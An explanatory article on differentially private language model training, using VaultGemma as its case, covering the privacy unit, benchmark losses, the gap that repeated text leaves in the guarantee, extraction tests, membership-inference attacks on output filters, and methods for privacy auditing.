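Google used DP-SGD for all of a language model's pre-training in *VaultGemma* (2025). The model has 1 billion parameters and uses the 13-trillion-token data mixture from the earlier Gemma 2 models. Its guarantee has ε ≤ 2 and δ ≤ 1.1 × 10<sup>-10</sup>. The **privacy unit**, the amount of data that counts as one sample in the definition, is a sequence of 1,024 tokens. Each training step used about 518,000 sequences, because a larger batch makes the noise smaller relative to the useful part of the update.

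The developers ran the standard test for discoverable extraction on about a million samples from the training data. They found no exact copies and no near-copies (which they defined as differing by up to 10%), whereas all earlier Gemma models had detectable memorisation.

Capability suffered considerably. The table compares VaultGemma with Gemma 3 1B, which Google trained without differential privacy, and with GPT-2 XL from 2019.

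| Benchmark score (%) | VaultGemma 1B | Gemma 3 1B | GPT-2 XL |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-E (easy science questions) | 51.8 | 71.3 | 51.1 |
| HellaSwag (choosing a plausible continuation) | 39.1 | 61.0 | 47.9 |
| TriviaQA (general knowledge) | 11.2 | 39.8 | 6.0 |

*The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models* (2026) also found a loss of factual accuracy. On science topics, the average factuality score was 39.5% for VaultGemma, 50.4% for Gemma 3 1B and 39.1% for GPT-2 XL. Some of the gap between VaultGemma and Gemma 3 may come from Gemma 3's newer design and training recipe.

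### Why repeated text falls outside the guarantee

VaultGemma's guarantee compares training with and without a single sequence. If a paragraph occurs in three sequences, removing one of them leaves two copies for the model to learn from. To compare a model trained on all three copies with one trained on none, the inequality has to be applied three times, which replaces ε with 3ε. The bound weakens very quickly:

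| Sequences that contain the text | Highest possible true-positive rate at a false-positive rate of 0.1% |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.74% |
| 2 | 5.5% |
| 3 | 40% |
| 4 or more | no limit |

Repeated sequences count as separate privacy units, according to the technical report. Google's sampling could include a document up to seven times, although for most sources it was fewer than three. Other websites may hold further copies, and a long document is split across several sequences even if it occurs only once. The guarantee therefore gives no meaningful protection to a novel as a whole or to a phone number that appears on five pages, though DP-SGD may still protect them in practice.

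A larger privacy unit would help. *How to DP-fy Your Data* (2025) describes user-level privacy, which covers everything one person contributed, as widely used in industry and perhaps the most meaningful choice. User-level privacy requires knowing who wrote each text, which is often impossible for web pages. It can also fail when several people share a secret, for example when three colleagues mention the same patient in their emails. The guide cites an argument that the ideal unit would be the secret itself, wherever it occurs, but a developer would then have to find every mention of it. Deduplication removes some copies but misses many near-duplicates.

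### What a low extraction rate establishes

Diwan, Wang and Alabi point out in *Extractable Memorization from Differentially Private Large Language Model* that VaultGemma's memorisation test probably misses the sequences most likely to be memorised. The extraction rates in other release reports probably miss them too. If the test's million samples were drawn at random, finding no copies would give 95% confidence that the extraction rate is below about three in a million. But the 13 trillion tokens of training data contain 130 billion passages of 100 tokens, so as many as 390,000 passages could still be extractable.

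A low extraction rate shows that the model seldom completes an ordinary training passage under the tested prompt length and decoding rule. It can also be compared with the rates of other models given the same test on the same data. The difference between VaultGemma and the earlier Gemma models is therefore evidence that DP-SGD reduces memorisation. It is much weaker evidence about heavily repeated passages, because a random sample includes very few of them.

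Developers have the training data, so they could test the riskiest text directly. They could group sequences by their number of copies, including near-duplicates, and publish the extraction rate for each group. They could also plant canaries with known numbers of copies to measure how much repetition it takes before the model leaks them. For personal data, the number of people whose details leaked would be more informative than a percentage of all tokens.

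### Filters hide memorisation

A developer can also compare a model's output with the training data and block exact matches. This filter lowers the measured extraction rate, but the memorised text remains in the model's parameters. A copy with one changed word may pass the filter, and anyone who can download the model can run it without the filter.

The HAMP defence shows how an audit can miss leakage that a defence hides but does not prevent. Part of HAMP replaces the classifier's confidence scores with random ones that keep the categories in the same order. The LiRA attack relies on those scores, so it found only 2.1% of members on ordinary images. Aerni and colleagues showed the classifier 18 shifted or mirrored versions of each image and recorded which ones it labelled correctly. This nearly tripled the attack's success, because the model still responded differently to its training images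 than to other images.

An exact-match filter can create the general membership test that language models otherwise lack. If the filter blocks any 50-token output that appears in the training data, someone could paste in a passage and ask the model to repeat it. If the model repeats other passages but the filter blocks this one, the passage is almost certainly in the training data, even if the model never memorised it. A developer can reduce this risk by letting the model repeat text from the prompt.

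Evidence on filters for language models is less detailed. In *Pop Quiz Attack*, Chen, Ma and colleagues (2026) turn training examples into multiple-choice questions and infer membership from the model's answers. Defences based on instructions, filters and differential privacy all weakened the attack, but none eliminated the risk.

### Auditing without retraining

Training even 64 copies of a large language model is too expensive for most audits. Newer methods train one model and flip a coin for each of many canaries to decide whether to include it in the training data. The auditor then guesses which canaries were included and may skip the uncertain ones. If the training satisfies differential privacy with ε = 2 and δ = 0, each guess has at most an 88% chance of being right. An auditor who gets 99 out of 100 guesses right can reject that guarantee, because if it held, such a result would occur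 in fewer than one in 20,000 audits.

An audit's result depends on which canaries it uses. Bordt and Pawelczyk compared three kinds within one pre-training run and found that random-noise watermarks were the easiest to detect, followed by secret tokens. For classifiers, Dorseuil and colleagues suggest choosing canaries with their score for exposed samples.

Audits are useful even when a model comes with a proof of privacy. *Rethinking the Security of DP-SGD* (2026) argues that the usual proof analyses a simpler process than the one some DP-SGD systems run. Its audits of four implementations, including the one in Meta's Opacus software, measured more leakage than the usual guarantee allows.

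Nobody can add canaries to a finished model. For such models, Yang and colleagues correct for mismatched non-members in three steps:

1. Learn from the available non-members how a text's membership score depends on its content.
2. Use this relationship to predict how non-members that resemble the training data would have scored.
3. Repeat the prediction between different groups of non-members, where the true scores are known, and subtract the typical error from the final estimate of leakage.

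The correction makes the audit less likely to mistake a difference in subject for a privacy leak. The correction can still fail if the members are unlike any of the available non-members. The auditor also has to choose which members to test, and a random selection will probably miss the few that are highly exposed.

Even a carefully designed audit may underestimate the risk. Haghifam, Smith and Ullman (2025), in *The Sample Complexity of Membership Inference and Privacy Auditing*, studied a simple case in which an algorithm publishes a noisy average of *n* data points. They proved that an attacker may need on the order of

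$$n+n^2\rho^2$$

further samples from the same population to match an attacker who knows the population perfectly, where ρ measures the added noise. For *n* = 1,000 and ρ = 0.5, this is about 251,000 samples. Current attacks use roughly as many samples as the training set contains, and their design prevents them from benefiting from more. The proof doesn't cover language models, but an attacker can easily collect billions of web pages, and a future attack might make better use of them than today's audits do.
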